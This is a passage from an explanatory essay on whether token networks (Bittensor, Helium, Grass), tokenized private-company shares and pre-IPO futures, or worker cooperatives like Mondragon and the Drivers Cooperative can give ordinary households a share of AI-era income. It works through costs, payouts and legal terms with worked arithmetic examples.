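Gaspar points out that venture capital also pays for AI companies that lose money, and that high payouts now may attract good miners whose work later earns real revenue. This is a reasonable hope, but a venture investor owns shares in the company that spends the money, whereas a subnet's team can develop a product with Bittensor's tokens and then take it elsewhere. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, an academic survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), finds that decentralized AI projects have mostly shown that their methods work, not that they cost less than ordinary AI services. Without evidence of lower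 costs, it's hard to tell how many customers would stay if the subsidy ended.

### What a newcomer needs

Bittensor requires no degree, interview or work permit, but it has few places. A typical subnet has room for 192 miners and 64 validators, so all 128 subnets together have about 24,600 miner places, and one operator can occupy many of them. According to Bittensor's mining guide, a newcomer pays a non-refundable entry fee that changes with demand. If the subnet is full, the newcomer replaces the miner who earns least. New miners can't be replaced for a limited period, by default 4,096 blocks, or less than 14 hours. After that, they can lose their place if they earn less than the other miners.

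The equipment miners need ranges from a good desktop computer to a small data center. Inference Labs' *Miner/Validator Resources* requires at least an eight-core processor, 32 GB of memory and a connection of 400 megabits per second in both directions. Its miners produce mathematical proofs that an AI model gave a certain answer, which doesn't require a graphics card. ByteLeap's *System Overview* requires at least an Nvidia RTX 3090, a high-end gaming card, and lets each miner connect up to 100 machines, so someone with one card competes against people with racks of them. Templar, a subnet that trained a large language model, required each participant to have eight Nvidia B200 data-center chips, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*.

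Meeting the minimum only lets a miner compete. Chutes tells its miners to provide their own servers with fixed internet addresses and as much ordinary memory as graphics memory, or 192 GB for a server with four 48 GB cards. They also have to run Kubernetes, software for managing fleets of servers. According to the guide, the main thing to improve is the program that decides which AI models to load and when. That work calls for an experienced systems engineer, so a laid-off call center worker would be no closer to doing it than to getting a job at a cloud company.

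The pay is a business's revenue, not a wage. If Chutes keeps the default split, its miners receive 2,952 tokens a day, worth about $32,000 in late November. Shared equally among 192 places, that comes to $61,000 a year each, before the cost of servers, electricity and the operator's time. The token had lost 35 percent in the previous 30 days, and the electricity bill doesn't fall with it. (The next networks, Helium and Grass, ask much less of a household.)

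### Who can change the rules

Someone who stakes in a subnet depends on its team and on the people who run the network. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind Templar and two other leading subnets, left Bittensor. It accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of the network, of keeping control while promising decentralization and of suspending its subnets' token payouts, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied suspending the payouts and said he had no power to do so.

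Whoever was right about the payouts, a small group controlled changes to the network. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* (2026) explains that three members of the Opentensor Foundation, which grew out of the original team, proposed changes, and the 12 validators with the most stake voted on them. Small holders could only choose a validator and hope it was among the 12. In February 2026, two months before Covenant left, Steeves presented a plan to replace the three with a rotating group of subnet operators and validators, as part of a move to fully decentralized governance by the end of the year.

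Covenant sold all its subnet tokens as it left, and their prices fell by as much as 40 percent almost immediately. People who had staked in those subnets had no claim on the company or on the 72-billion-parameter model that its miners had trained, although the work was open source and others could continue it. Steeves then proposed that teams lock up their tokens to keep ownership of a subnet. Gaspar notes that a team could still sell its locked tokens privately.

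## Helium and Grass: tokens paid for home hardware and internet connections

Bittensor's miners need servers and the skill to run them. A household can join Helium with a radio device, a power outlet and an internet connection, and can join Grass with just a browser extension. The industry calls such systems DePIN, for decentralized physical infrastructure networks. The crypto research firm Messari coined the term in 2022, according to *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (2026). The survey describes the intended loop, in which people install equipment to earn tokens and the equipment expands the network's coverage and range of services.

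### What a Helium host does

Helium launched its network in 2019. A host bought a "hotspot" for about $500, according to Fortune (2022), and the device relayed small messages from things like pet-tracking collars and flood meters. Hosts earned a token called HNT. *Techno-Economic Assessment in Communications* (2023) explains that they earned it both for carrying data and for "proof of coverage", in which a hotspot sends the network cryptographic evidence of where it was at a given time. Proof of coverage let Helium pay people to build a network before anyone used it.

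Helium pays hosts in newly created HNT, not directly from customers' payments. When a customer pays in dollars, the system converts the dollars to HNT and burns it in exchange for data credits, which always cost $0.00001 each, as Blockworks describes. Hosts can therefore earn far more than customers pay, as long as somebody wants to buy HNT.

### Why the reward per host falls

The network at first created 5 million HNT a month, according to ForkLog. That fell to 2.5 million in August 2021 and was due to halve every two years after that. New hosts don't make the pool any larger, so

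average reward = tokens created for hosts × price of HNT ÷ number of hosts

Suppose the pool is worth $1 million a month. Split equally, it pays 1,000 hosts $1,000 each or 50,000 hosts $20 each. As with airdrop farmers, people stop joining when the reward no longer covers the cost. If hosts want their $500 back within two years, they need $21 a month, which the pool can pay to about 48,000 of them. In practice, more hosts probably joined than the rewards could repay in that time, because manufacturers were slow to deliver and rewards had fallen by the time buyers received their hardware.

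The average hotspot earned 33,000 HNT a month in August 2019 and 2 HNT a month in 2022, according to BeInCrypto. The halving of HNT issuance cut earnings by a factor of two. New hosts account for nearly all the rest of the drop, a factor of about 8,000.

### Who the first hosts were

With a fixed pool, the people who join first get most of the tokens. According to Business2Community, a Forbes investigation published in September 2022 identified 30 wallets that belonged to Helium's executives and employees, their friends and families, and early investors, and the security firm CertiK verified the finding. Those wallets mined 3.5 million HNT in the first three months, almost half of the total, worth $192 million at the token's peak price.

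Insiders also received tokens without mining them, because a fixed share of all new HNT went to early employees of Nova Labs, the company behind Helium, and to its investors. This share was still 30 percent, and due to fall to 15, when Helium published a proposal to give the remaining 11 million tokens to participants instead. If insiders mined half of the other 70 percent, 35 percent was left for everyone else, close to the roughly 30 percent that BeInCrypto reports. Insiders would then have received most of the tokens, as Protos reports in *Helium insiders owned majority of crypto tokens, Forbes reveals*.

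Amir Haleem, then the chief executive, answered that Helium had given hotspots to staff, family and friends and did not need to disclose it. Somebody had to run the first hotspots, and Schwartz (2022) points out in *Embattled Helium is attempting a second act as a crypto-powered mobile network* that the practice is common in the industry. But the public went on to spend about $500 million on hotspots for what Helium called "The People's Network", and how much of the early supply had gone to insiders was relevant to their decision to buy.

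### What one hotspot earned

Schwartz followed a host named Max Gold, who put a hotspot in a Houston high-rise in early 2021 and made around $16,000 in one month. In September 2022 the same hotspot was making about $10 a month. Gold paid nothing for his first hotspot, because a company called Emrit supplied it in return for 80 percent of the earnings. A host who had paid $500 for the device would have earned that back in a day at the 2021 rate, but would have needed more than four years at the 2022 rate.

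Gold is close to the kind of person token ownership is supposed to help. An offshore drilling company laid Gold off in May 2021, and income from Helium replaced the wage, peaking at a rate in the mid-six figures. But most of that income seems to have come from a business that found good sites for other people's hotspots and took a cut. When the rewards fell, Gold scaled the business down.

Customers had never paid much to use the network. Over 30 days in 2022, all the devices on it generated $1,151 in data fees, or about a cent for each of the roughly 90,000 hotspots that people installed in November 2021 alone. BeInCrypto, summarizing Forbes, puts Helium's income at $92,000 from use of the network and $53.3 million from hotspot buyers.

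### What phone companies pay now

Helium has since found real customers. Nova Labs started a phone service, Helium Mobile, which offered a nationwide plan from December 2023. The service was still unprofitable when Nova Labs sold it in June 2026, according to *Andrew Yang’s upstart cell phone business acquires Helium Mobile* (Kubinec, 2026). Nova Labs kept the more promising business, called carrier offload. When an AT&T or T-Mobile subscriber comes near a Helium Wi-Fi hotspot, their phone can switch to it, which takes traffic off the carrier's towers.

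The best figures on Helium are in Blockworks' *Q2 2026 Quarterly Report* (2026). The report includes a commentary by Helium's new chief executive, so it isn't fully independent, but the token figures come from a public blockchain. From April to June the network handled 9,851 terabytes of data for carriers and took in $3.35 million. Two carriers accounted for essentially all the traffic.

Most of that income was earned at a price that no longer applies. In early June Nova Labs cut the rate it charged the network's carrier traffic from $0.50 per gigabyte to about $0.10, because carriers were paying only about that much and the rest was a subsidy. Income fell from about $47,000 a day to $9,500, or $3.5 million a year. If all of it went to the 11,939 hosts, each would receive an average of $290 a year. The same total would make up the missing $6,000 for 578 households like the one in the earlier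 examples.

The reward pool was worth $1.5 million in the quarter. If the mobile network received all of it and paid 70 percent for carrying data, as its rules then provided, the average active site earned about $24 a month. Since July 29, 2026, new rules have tied hosts' pay to the carriers' rate, with a target minimum of $0.05 per gigabyte and a maximum of $0.30. An average site carries about 226 gigabytes a month.

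| | Earnings per month | Time to repay a $500 device |
|---|---|---|
| Gold's hotspot, early 2021 | $16,000 | 1 day |
| The same hotspot, September 2022 | $10 | 50 months |
| Average active mobile site, April to June 2026 | $24 | 21 months |
| Average traffic at the new minimum | $11 | 44 months |
| Average traffic at the new maximum | $68 | 7 months |

The $500 is the 2022 price of the original hotspot, and the table leaves out electricity, the internet bill, and hosts whose hotspots carry no data. Fierce Network's *Andrew Yang's Noble Mobile acquires Helium Mobile* puts the number of hotspots at 137,000, while Blockworks counts about 14,500 sites that carry data on a given day. The two counts may treat a venue with many access points differently, but many hotspots must be idle. Idle hotspots now earn nothing, because Helium has ended proof of coverage. Helium argues that paying hotspots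 "for simply existing" took rewards from the hosts who served users.

Busy sites don't earn much either. At a music festival in Florida, a professional operator's 13 hotspots carried 1,900 gigabytes for 9,500 people over four days. At the carriers' full rate, that traffic was worth $190. Much of Helium's growth now comes from hotels, shops and other venues that add their existing Wi-Fi to the network through software. One partner aims for 5,000 locations.

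Fixed pools hurt busy hosts as well as idle ones. Helium reports that the reward per gigabyte fell from a target of $0.50 to about $0.10 while traffic quadrupled. The extra traffic alone would have cut the rate to $0.125, and the falling price of HNT caused the rest of the drop. According to Solana Compass, a draft from August 2026 would raise the minimum from 50 to 80 percent of the carriers' rate, which would increase the average site's earnings from $11 to $18 a month. Nova Labs would pay the difference from its own rewards until July 2027.

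### What HNT holders can count on

A host who keeps the tokens also owns a small part of the network. For a while this stake looked good because the supply of HNT was shrinking. Between April and June 2026, carriers' payments burned 4.4 million HNT while the network created only 2 million. But HNT was trading at $0.515 in June, 99 percent below its 2021 peak of $54.88, according to The Defiant's *Amir Haleem Steps Down as CEO of Nova Labs*.

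The company can also withdraw its support for the token. In August 2025 Helium Mobile began using all its subscribers' payments to buy and burn HNT. These purchases made up $2.9 million of the $5.2 million burned in the last quarter of that year, according to Blockworks' *Helium Token Holder Report Q42025* (2026). Haleem ended them in January 2026, SolanaFloor reports.

The July vote that changed hosts' pay also approved creating about 141 million more HNT over three years to pay for operations and expansion. The tokens go to a fund that Nova Labs administers. In the first year the fund receives about 196,000 HNT a day, while ordinary rewards total about 20,500 a day. With 182.5 million HNT in existence, the new tokens will shrink each holder's share by 44 percent, not counting any burning. At June's price the new tokens were worth $73 million, which is what carriers would pay over 21 years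 at the new rate.

The price of HNT fell 53 percent after Helium published the plan, and many holders objected, according to SolanaFloor. The plan still got the two-thirds majority it needed. Only people who lock up their HNT can vote, and just 6.7 percent of the supply was locked. Helium's management argues that carriers want more coverage than the network can pay to build, and companies do issue new shares for such reasons. An advisory council, with five of its seven members elected by the community, can call a vote to stop the new tokens. If the expansion into Mexico and Brazil succeeds, a smaller share of the network may be worth more, but small holders had little say in whether to take that risk.

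### Grass: lending an internet connection to AI companies

Grass is more relevant to the argument about AI because its customers are AI companies. Users install software that shares their spare bandwidth. Grass sends requests for public web pages through their connections, cleans the results and sells them as training data. Websites often block requests from data centers, but requests from homes look like they come from ordinary visitors. Allen and colleagues report that customers pay the Grass Foundation under private contracts, and that users earn a token called GRASS based on how long they are connected and how much of their bandwidth Grass uses.

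Estimates of Grass's size differ. Datawallet's *Grass Explained* gives 8.5 million users in 2026, while Whatsertrade's *What Is Grass Crypto?* (2026) gives 2.5 million nodes. A node is a connected device or account, so either figure may count some people more than once.

BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports that Grass had about $12.8 million in revenue in the last quarter of 2025, more than $10 million of it in October and November. That leaves less than $2.8 million for December, so the income may depend on a few large orders. The revenue figure comes from Grass. There is no independent figure for its revenue or for what an average user earns, and Grass doesn't publish its full customer list, according to CryptoGuide. BlockEden.xyz also published the estimate of Bittensor's revenue that was hard to reconcile with other records.

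Even if the revenue figure is right, the foundation could pay each user only 50 cents a month if it passed all of it on to 8.5 million users, or $1.71 if there are 2.5 million. Some users may earn more, but any average payout above these amounts has to come from people who buy GRASS, not from AI companies. A year of revenue at that rate would make up the missing $6,000 for about 8,500 households, or one in a thousand of the 8.5 million users.

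Users have no right to the revenue. A "fee switch" that would use some of it to buy back and burn GRASS is still only planned, as Uniswap's was for years. Own Your Mind's *Grass*, an anonymous review, describes closed code, a foundation that does not show where the money goes, and governance that exists only in the documentation.

### Rent, wages and ownership

A Helium host or Grass user who unplugs stops earning, while a shareholder in a phone company can cancel their internet connection and still receive dividends. By this test, both networks pay for a service, though the service takes almost no work to provide.

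A Helium hotspot is partly capital that earns its owner income, as a landlord's property earns rent, because good locations are scarce. Gold's high-rise earned more than a house in a quiet street. But the advantage goes to people who already have good locations, such as hotels and shops. Grass users lack even this advantage, because *Are you a DePIN?* (2025) classes what they contribute as fungible, meaning that one person's connection is as good as another's. Grass therefore has no reason to pay anyone more than the least that millions of people will accept.

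Hosts could turn their pay into ownership by saving it. Someone who earned $24 a month and kept all of it would have $290 of HNT after a year, if the price held. Locking it up would earn about 4 percent, or $12 a year, while the new tokens alone add 39 percent to the supply in the first twelve months. Of some 535,700 addresses that held HNT in mid-2026, only about 5,900 had at least 1,000 tokens, worth $515 in June.

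Grass users don't own what their connections help to produce. Data costs almost nothing to copy, as Allen and colleagues note, so a company can sell the same collection to many buyers. If Grass sells one set of web pages to ten AI companies, it still pays the users who fetched it only for the bandwidth.

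## Tokenized shares in OpenAI and SpaceX

Networks that hand out tokens earn little compared with the leading AI companies, and token holders rarely have a right to any of the networks' earnings. The value of a tokenized share instead follows a company's share price, so someone who can't buy OpenAI shares can still gain when investors value OpenAI more highly.

The best-known offer came from the American trading app Robinhood at the end of June 2025. According to Quartz, Robinhood let customers in the European Union trade tokens on more than 200 US-listed stocks and funds, and added tokens tied to two private companies, OpenAI and SpaceX. SpaceX has since merged with Elon Musk's AI startup xAI, so it is now partly an AI company. *Tokenized stocks are the next big fintech buzzword* (Schwartz, 2025) reports that Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, held up a metal cylinder with "the keys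 to the first-ever stock tokens for OpenAI" at the launch in Cannes.

Robinhood gave €5 (about $6) in OpenAI and SpaceX tokens to EU customers who started trading by July 7. The tokens came from pools of $1 million for OpenAI and $500,000 for SpaceX. At $6 each, the OpenAI pool would have covered about 167,000 people.

### From the company to the customer

Neither the customer nor Robinhood owns a share. Robinhood's *Stock Token giveaway* page, which gives the legal terms, describes two intermediaries between the customer and the shares. The first is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a shell that exists only to hold one investment.

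| Who | What they hold | What the customer loses at this link |
|---|---|---|
| The SPV | SpaceX preferred shares, or OpenAI convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) | The company's consent |
| Robinhood Europe | Units in the SPV | The vote |
| The customer | A contract with Robinhood Europe, recorded as a token | Protection if Robinhood goes bankrupt |

Consent matters because private companies control who may own their shares. OpenAI (2025) treats any direct or indirect transfer without its written approval as void, and its list of unauthorized offers includes SPVs and tokens. It warns that such a purchase may "carry no economic value to you" and that the underlying shares could also become invalid. A dispute between OpenAI and an SPV could therefore wipe out a token holder's investment.

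Quartz reports that the votes stay with Robinhood. But Robinhood holds only units in a special purpose vehicle (SPV), so whoever runs the SPV may cast the votes instead. The price can also drift from the value of the underlying shares, since SPV units often trade above or below it.

The least visible thing token holders give up is protection if the broker goes bankrupt. Someone who buys a share through an ordinary broker still owns it if the broker fails, but a token holder has only Robinhood Europe's promise to pay. Robinhood's tokens on listed stocks are the same kind of contract, and it warns their buyers that they could lose everything if it becomes insolvent.

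Robinhood makes only a narrow promise to holders of the private-company tokens. They may sell the tokens back to Robinhood if and when it allows this. Robinhood set the tokens' starting value by its own method and doesn't guarantee that it holds enough SPV units to match them. If it has to give up those units, it can close the tokens at whatever price it got. For example, if a customer had €50 in OpenAI tokens and the SPV paid out only 40 percent of its value after a dispute with OpenAI, the customer would get €20.

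### OpenAI's warning and Robinhood's defense

Two days after the launch, OpenAI announced that the tokens "are not OpenAI equity" and that it had neither approved nor endorsed them. Tenev conceded that they weren't technically equity but said they gave small investors exposure to private companies.

The Bank of Lithuania, which supervises Robinhood's European company, then asked how the tokens worked and whether they blurred the line between shares and derivatives, according to The Block's *Robinhood engages with regulators over tokenized equities* (2025). CryptoRank quotes Tenev's reply that the tokens would "withstand the highest form of scrutiny". The bank did not stop the offer. Robinhood ran a second giveaway until August 21, giving each new customer €5 in SpaceX tokens and €50 in OpenAI tokens. The European company still has its license from the bank.

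Robinhood's main defense is that shutting ordinary investors out of private companies is worse. American law restricts most sales of private shares to "accredited" investors, who need a high income or about a million dollars in wealth. Republic, an investment platform that sells its own SpaceX-linked token, says that 99 percent of people worldwide don't qualify. As heise online's *How Robinhood is causing trouble with fake OpenAI and SpaceX shares* notes, Facebook, Airbnb and Uber gained much of their value before ordinary investors could buy in.

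This is a serious argument because a token on OpenAI is the closest product people can buy to the insurance that households lack in Chen's model.

But private companies publish far less than listed ones, as Schwartz points out, so a small investor has little information to judge them by. The companies also have reasons to keep their shares off the market. Heise online reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, worries that employees who can easily sell their shares develop a "mercenary mindset".

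Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI. Anthropic (2026) does not allow SPVs to acquire its stock and advises people to assume that any indirect offer is invalid. In May 2026 it named eight trading platforms as unauthorized, including the well-known Hiive and Forge. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) concludes that many people, and even institutions, may think they own Anthropic shares when they don't. Hackett writes in a16z crypto's *The race to own AI* that demand continues "even when ownership itself is synthetic or uncertain". Some of that demand may come from buyers who don't know what they are buying.

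### When SpaceX went public

SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on June 12, 2026, at $135 a share. Holders of SpaceX tokens had been waiting for the listing, and what they received depended on who had issued their tokens.

Robinhood's customers had to keep waiting to sell their tokens. The shares in its SPV came under a lock-up, a period after a listing when early investors may not sell, and Robinhood applied the same lock-up to the tokens. It expected to release the first batch in August, more than a year after the first giveaway. According to Tokenomist's schedule, the last of the 180-day lock-up ends on December 8. The wait hasn't cost holders money so far, because SpaceX was trading at about $144 in mid-November. But a recipient who lost a job during the lock-up couldn't have sold locked tokens to pay a bill.

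PreStocks, an issuer in the British Virgin Islands, sold tokens backed by agreements to buy SpaceX shares. Holders must swap them for a token tied to the listed stock by March 12, 2027, according to DefiLlama's *SpaceX PreStocks*, whereas ordinary shareholders face no such deadline.

Other buyers got no shares. xStocks, which issues tokens backed by listed shares it holds in custody, was supposed to supply SpaceX stock at the offer price to customers of several crypto exchanges. The Defiant quotes Arjun Sethi, co-head of the company behind the exchange Kraken, promising that people in 110 countries could register from their phones. Dina (2026) reports in *Crypto exchanges promised SpaceX IPO access through tokenized stock* that Binance Wallet, Bybit and Bitget Wallet canceled their offers on the day of the listing because xStocks had not delivered the shares. More than $1 billion in orders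 went unfilled. Investors had asked for about four times as many shares as SpaceX was selling, and tokenizing shares doesn't increase the supply.

Data on who holds such tokens are scarce. Solana Compass' *SpaceX PreStocks (SPACEX) Price* listed 11,065 holders of the PreStocks token, who together held $3.9 million, an average of $353 each. That is about three weeks of lost pay for the household that lost $6,000 a year. The typical holder probably had less, since a few large accounts usually raise the average, and some of the holders are likely to be exchanges or second accounts. The same page showed only $639 of liquidity (money available to trade against) and no trades that day, so even an average holder would have had trouble selling at the quoted price.

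### Futures on companies that aren't listed

Crypto traders can also bet on AI companies through perpetual futures, which are contracts with no end date between two traders. If the price rises, the seller pays the buyer, and if it falls, the buyer pays the seller. No shares change hands, so there is no transfer for OpenAI or Anthropic to refuse.

A company that hasn't listed has no official share price, so the exchange needs a substitute, and Talos describes two. Until the company lists, one platform uses the futures' own trading price. Another, Ventuals, mixes its own trading prices with data from funding rounds and private sales. It quotes the company's value in billions of dollars, so a price of 1,300 means $1.3 trillion.

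These prices can be good forecasts. When the AI chip maker Cerebras listed in May 2026, its future on the trading platform Hyperliquid was within 1.3 percent of the $350 opening price, according to Ved's *Hyperliquid*. Supporters also argue that these futures give ordinary investors access. The Block's *As SpaceX's listing nears, are pre-IPO perps crypto’s next big market?* quotes one who says that ordinary investors had no other way to gain exposure to one company while its valuation rose from $56.4 billion to $106.8 billion.

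Traders had bought and sold $2.94 billion of pre-listing futures across ten platforms by June 10, according to CoinMarketCap's *The Pre-IPO Market, On-Chain* (2026), but most of that was the same money being traded repeatedly. Ved puts the SpaceX contracts still open just before the listing at over $215 million, about 0.25% of the $86 billion in shares SpaceX sold.

Buyers of those contracts did worse than buyers of the shares. The SpaceX future averaged $155 just before the listing. Someone who bought at that price and held until mid-November had lost 7 percent, while someone who got shares at $135 had gained 7 percent. Borrowing makes the difference larger. Kraken's *Trade Anthropic and Open AI at up to 5x leverage* advertises futures in which a $1,000 deposit controls $5,000 of exposure. At that ratio, the 7 percent loss would have taken about a third of the deposit, and a 20 percent fall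 would take all of it.

Futures also fail the income test, because one trader's gains are another's losses. Traders as a group therefore receive none of an AI company's profits.

### American and European rules

In January 2026, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described two ways for an outside firm to tokenize a company's shares. Their statement, SEC (2026), has no legal force of its own. With a custodial token, the firm keeps real shares and the token records the customer's indirect ownership of them. With a synthetic token, the firm issues its own security or contract linked to the share price, and the holder gets no rights from the company. Robinhood's OpenAI token fits the description of a synthetic token.

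Many synthetic tokens count as "security-based swaps", which a firm can sell to the public only if it registers them and they trade on a national exchange. Otherwise it can sell them only to "eligible contract participants", which for an individual generally means having more than $10 million invested. This rule is meant to protect small investors, but it limits private-company tokens of this kind to the very rich.

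On September 17, 2026, the commission issued a broader, five-year exemption for blockchain trading venues. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the conditions. The token must represent an exchange-listed stock and carry the same voting, dividend and liquidation rights. If a firm other than the listed company issues the token, the company must get advance notice and a chance to object. Venues can't lend customers money to buy tokens, and synthetic tokens don't qualify.

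The EU allows more. Its regulation on crypto-assets, MiCA, doesn't cover tokens that count as financial instruments, so Robinhood's tokens come under the older rules for derivatives. Customers have to answer questions about their finances and take a knowledge test, but Robinhood doesn't need OpenAI's approval.

Under these rules, Americans may soon trade a token with full shareholder rights in SpaceX, but anyone with a brokerage account can already buy SpaceX shares. Tokens would widen access to companies that haven't listed, but there the holder gets only a promise from an intermediary, and most of the products aren't open to Americans.

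### Access and distribution

Suppose all of these problems were solved, so that OpenAI approved a token with votes and dividends, regulators everywhere allowed it, and anyone could buy a dollar's worth. Everyone would then have access, but the distribution of ownership would still depend on who had money to buy tokens.

Take two colleagues at a call center who each lose $6,000 a year in pay when a chatbot takes over part of their work. One has $20,000 in savings and the other has none. The first puts $5,000 into the token, its price doubles within a year, and the $5,000 gain covers ten months of the lost pay. The second had the same right to buy and gains nothing, because

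gain = money invested × rate of return

and the money invested is zero. Even the first colleague can't rely on this for long. To replace $6,000 every year from $20,000, the token would have to rise 30 percent a year, every year, with the saver selling the gain each time. If it halved in the first year instead, the saver would have lost $10,000 on top of the wages.

Listed stocks are a precedent for tokenized shares. Americans have been able to buy stocks for generations and can now do so on a phone without paying commission, yet the poorer half of households still owns almost none. Some people stay out for reasons other than lack of money, but cheaper access has not spread ownership to people without savings.

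Robinhood's giveaway gave tokens to people who paid nothing, provided they opened a trading account and passed its checks. If OpenAI's value rose tenfold, the larger gift of €50 would become €500, or about five weeks of the missing pay. Some 2026 plans propose giving shares to the whole public, which would include the second colleague, but ordinary shares would work just as well as tokens for this.

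## Mondragon and the Drivers Cooperative: ownership through membership

A worker cooperative would give the second colleague, who has no savings, another way to become an owner, because people join it through their job. Such businesses have existed since the 1830s, according to Virginie Pérotin's *The Performance of Workers' Cooperatives*, so there is far more evidence about them than about tokens.

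### How a cooperative assigns ownership

The members of a cooperative own the business they work for or buy from. Each member has one vote, however much capital they put in, whereas a DAO usually gives one vote per token. Members share the surplus (the revenue left after costs) according to how much they worked or, in a consumer cooperative, how much they bought. They can't sell their membership on a market. Members who leave take their own capital with them and lose their vote.

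Suppose two members share a surplus of €9,000. Ana has €40,000 in the business and works half time, and Jon has €10,000 in it and works full time at the same hourly rate. An ordinary company would divide the money by capital, so Ana would get €7,200 and Jon €1,800. In a worker cooperative,

member's share = surplus × member's pay ÷ total pay of all members

so Ana gets €3,000 and Jon €6,000.

Pérotin, an economist at Leeds University Business School, adds that every category of employee must be able to join and that most employees must be members. By this definition, a law firm owned by its lawyers is not a worker cooperative if the secretaries can't become partners. Pérotin's *What do we really know about worker co-operatives?* counts at least 25,000 worker cooperatives in Italy, about 17,000 in Spain, 2,600 in France and 500 to 600 in the UK.

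### Mondragon

The best-known group of worker cooperatives began in 1956, when five former students of a priest in the Basque town of Mondragón started a small factory. The group now makes car parts and machine tools and runs a bank, a supermarket chain and a university. Mondragon's *Annual Report 2025* gives sales of €11.3 billion, a profit of €618.8 million and an average workforce of 71,415.

A new member pays an entry contribution of about €16,000 in recent years, usually with the option of paying in installments out of their wages. The money goes into an individual capital account. Each year the cooperative puts part of its surplus into a common reserve and part into education and community projects, and credits the rest to the members' accounts. The accounts earn interest, but members generally can't withdraw the capital until they retire or leave, and they never get a share of the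 reserve.

If a cooperative credited a member with €3,000 a year for 20 years, the account would reach €76,000, including the entry contribution, and would earn €3,800 a year at 5 percent. Treating a euro as a dollar, that is nearly two thirds of the $6,000 that the household in the earlier examples lost. None of the token networks has given an ordinary participant anything close to this, though the member needs 20 years in a steady job to get it.

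Members also vote on pay scales, and in most of the cooperatives the top manager earns no more than about six times as much as the lowest-paid member. Each cooperative puts at least 13 percent of its profit into a fund for its division, partly to cover each other's losses. If two cooperatives earned €10 million and €6 million while a third lost €3 million, the first two would put in at least €2.08 million, enough to cover about two thirds of the loss.

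These transfers don't make the divisions equal. The bank earned €305 million in 2025, almost half of the total, and the industrial companies earned €251.5 million, or about €9,300 per worker. That leaves roughly €62 million for everything else, including the shops, which employ 40,078 people. Even if the shops earned all of it, that would be about €1,550 per shop worker.

Many of Mondragon's workers aren't members. When Pérotin wrote, only 40.3 percent of employees were, and the group had 110 cooperatives and 289 non-cooperative subsidiaries. In 2025, 9,708 of its industrial workers were at factories outside Spain. To a subsidiary's employees, the members are much like any other shareholders.

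### What happened at Fagor

Fagor Electrodomésticos, which made refrigerators and washing machines, grew out of that first factory. It borrowed to expand abroad, and then sales collapsed in Spain's housing crisis. In the autumn of 2013 the other cooperatives refused to put in more money, and Fagor, with about 5,600 workers worldwide, went bankrupt.

Its members lost their jobs and the capital in their accounts at the same time, and some had also lent savings to the company. A member with the €76,000 account above would have lost a salary and the asset that might have replaced part of it, while an employee with the same sum in an index fund would have lost only the salary. This is a serious weakness in any plan to protect workers by giving them a stake in their own employer, because the stake loses its value when they need it.

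The group did find many members jobs in other cooperatives or help them retire early. Mondragon still moves members between cooperatives, and its welfare fund, LagunAro, had €177.6 million for employment assistance at the end of 2025, when 410 people were in long-term unemployment. LagunAro also holds members' pensions separately from their employer's capital. But redeployment works only while other cooperatives are hiring, and few would be if AI reduced the need for labor at most of them at once.

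### The Drivers Cooperative

The Drivers Cooperative in New York tried to bring worker ownership to a digital platform, as Mondragon's founders had brought it to a factory. It grew out of a class for Uber drivers that Erik Forman, a labor organizer, ran in 2019. More than 300 drivers wanted one of the two dozen places, according to Forman's *Materialization*. *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (Tortorici, 2026), a study based on fieldwork and 16 interviews, describes the public launch in May 2021, when hundreds of drivers received ownership certificates. Unlike early users of a crypto exchange, most of these drivers had low incomes and little capital. Migrants make up 91 percent of the city's drivers.

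The cooperative took a 15 percent commission, according to Khafagy (2024) in *The Rise and Fall of NYC's Driver-Owned Ride-Share*. In *The Drivers Cooperative*, its profile on the jobs site Idealist, the cooperative says that Uber and Lyft take up to 40 percent. Forman estimates that the platforms keep $1.5 billion of the $6 billion that riders in the city pay, an average of 25 percent. At that rate, a driver would get $75 from a $100 fare on Uber or Lyft. The cooperative charged riders about 5 percent less, so its driver would get 85 percent of $95, or $80.75, which is about 8 percent more. John (2024), in *Innovator Update*, written for one of the cooperative's funders, similarly puts its pay rates at about 10 percent above the minimum that Uber and Lyft must pay.

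The cooperative also promised $30 an hour to drivers who followed certain rules, compared with an average of $19 at Uber. Three drivers told Khafagy that they never got it, and one said that after expenses they made $15 or $16. Both sides may be right, because the guarantee was for pay before vehicle costs, which Forman says take half of every dollar drivers earn. If the $19 was what Uber drivers had left after costs, the cooperative's drivers were no better off. The cooperative says it paid $225,117 from February 2022 to November 2023 to bring drivers up to $30 an hour, on top of $9 million for trips. It had paused the guarantee by July 2024.

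The Drivers Cooperative's *Audited Financial Statements* show why it could not easily pay more.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $535,318 | $6,109,126 |
| Paid to drivers | $450,582 | $5,245,966 |
| Technology, surcharges and dispatch | $25,229 | $306,556 |
| Staff, offices and other overhead | $377,923 | $1,208,834 |
| Operating loss | $318,416 | $652,230 |
| Grants | $135,706 | $778,142 |
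| Result after grants | −$182,710 | $125,912 |

After direct costs, the cooperative kept about nine cents of each dollar of sales in 2022. At that margin, it would have needed $13.3 million in sales to cover its overhead, more than twice its actual sales. The operating loss leaves out most of the cost of a new app, because the cooperative recorded the $557,559 it spent on the app that year as an investment. Members' capital accounts were at zero.

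Consumers hardly used the service. Their bookings brought in $140,319 in 2022, 2 percent of sales and a third less than the year before. About half of the income came from Access-A-Ride, New York's transport service for people with disabilities, and another third from other government contracts.

### How the cooperative lost its app

Tortorici traces the crisis that followed to the app. The cooperative needed engineers who cost $150 to $200 an hour, while its drivers made $20 to $40. Drivers wanted to spend less on software, and the engineers were exhausted. Most of the technical team resigned in the summer of 2022, blaming Forman's management. Forman told Khafagy that the engineers didn't want to answer to drivers.

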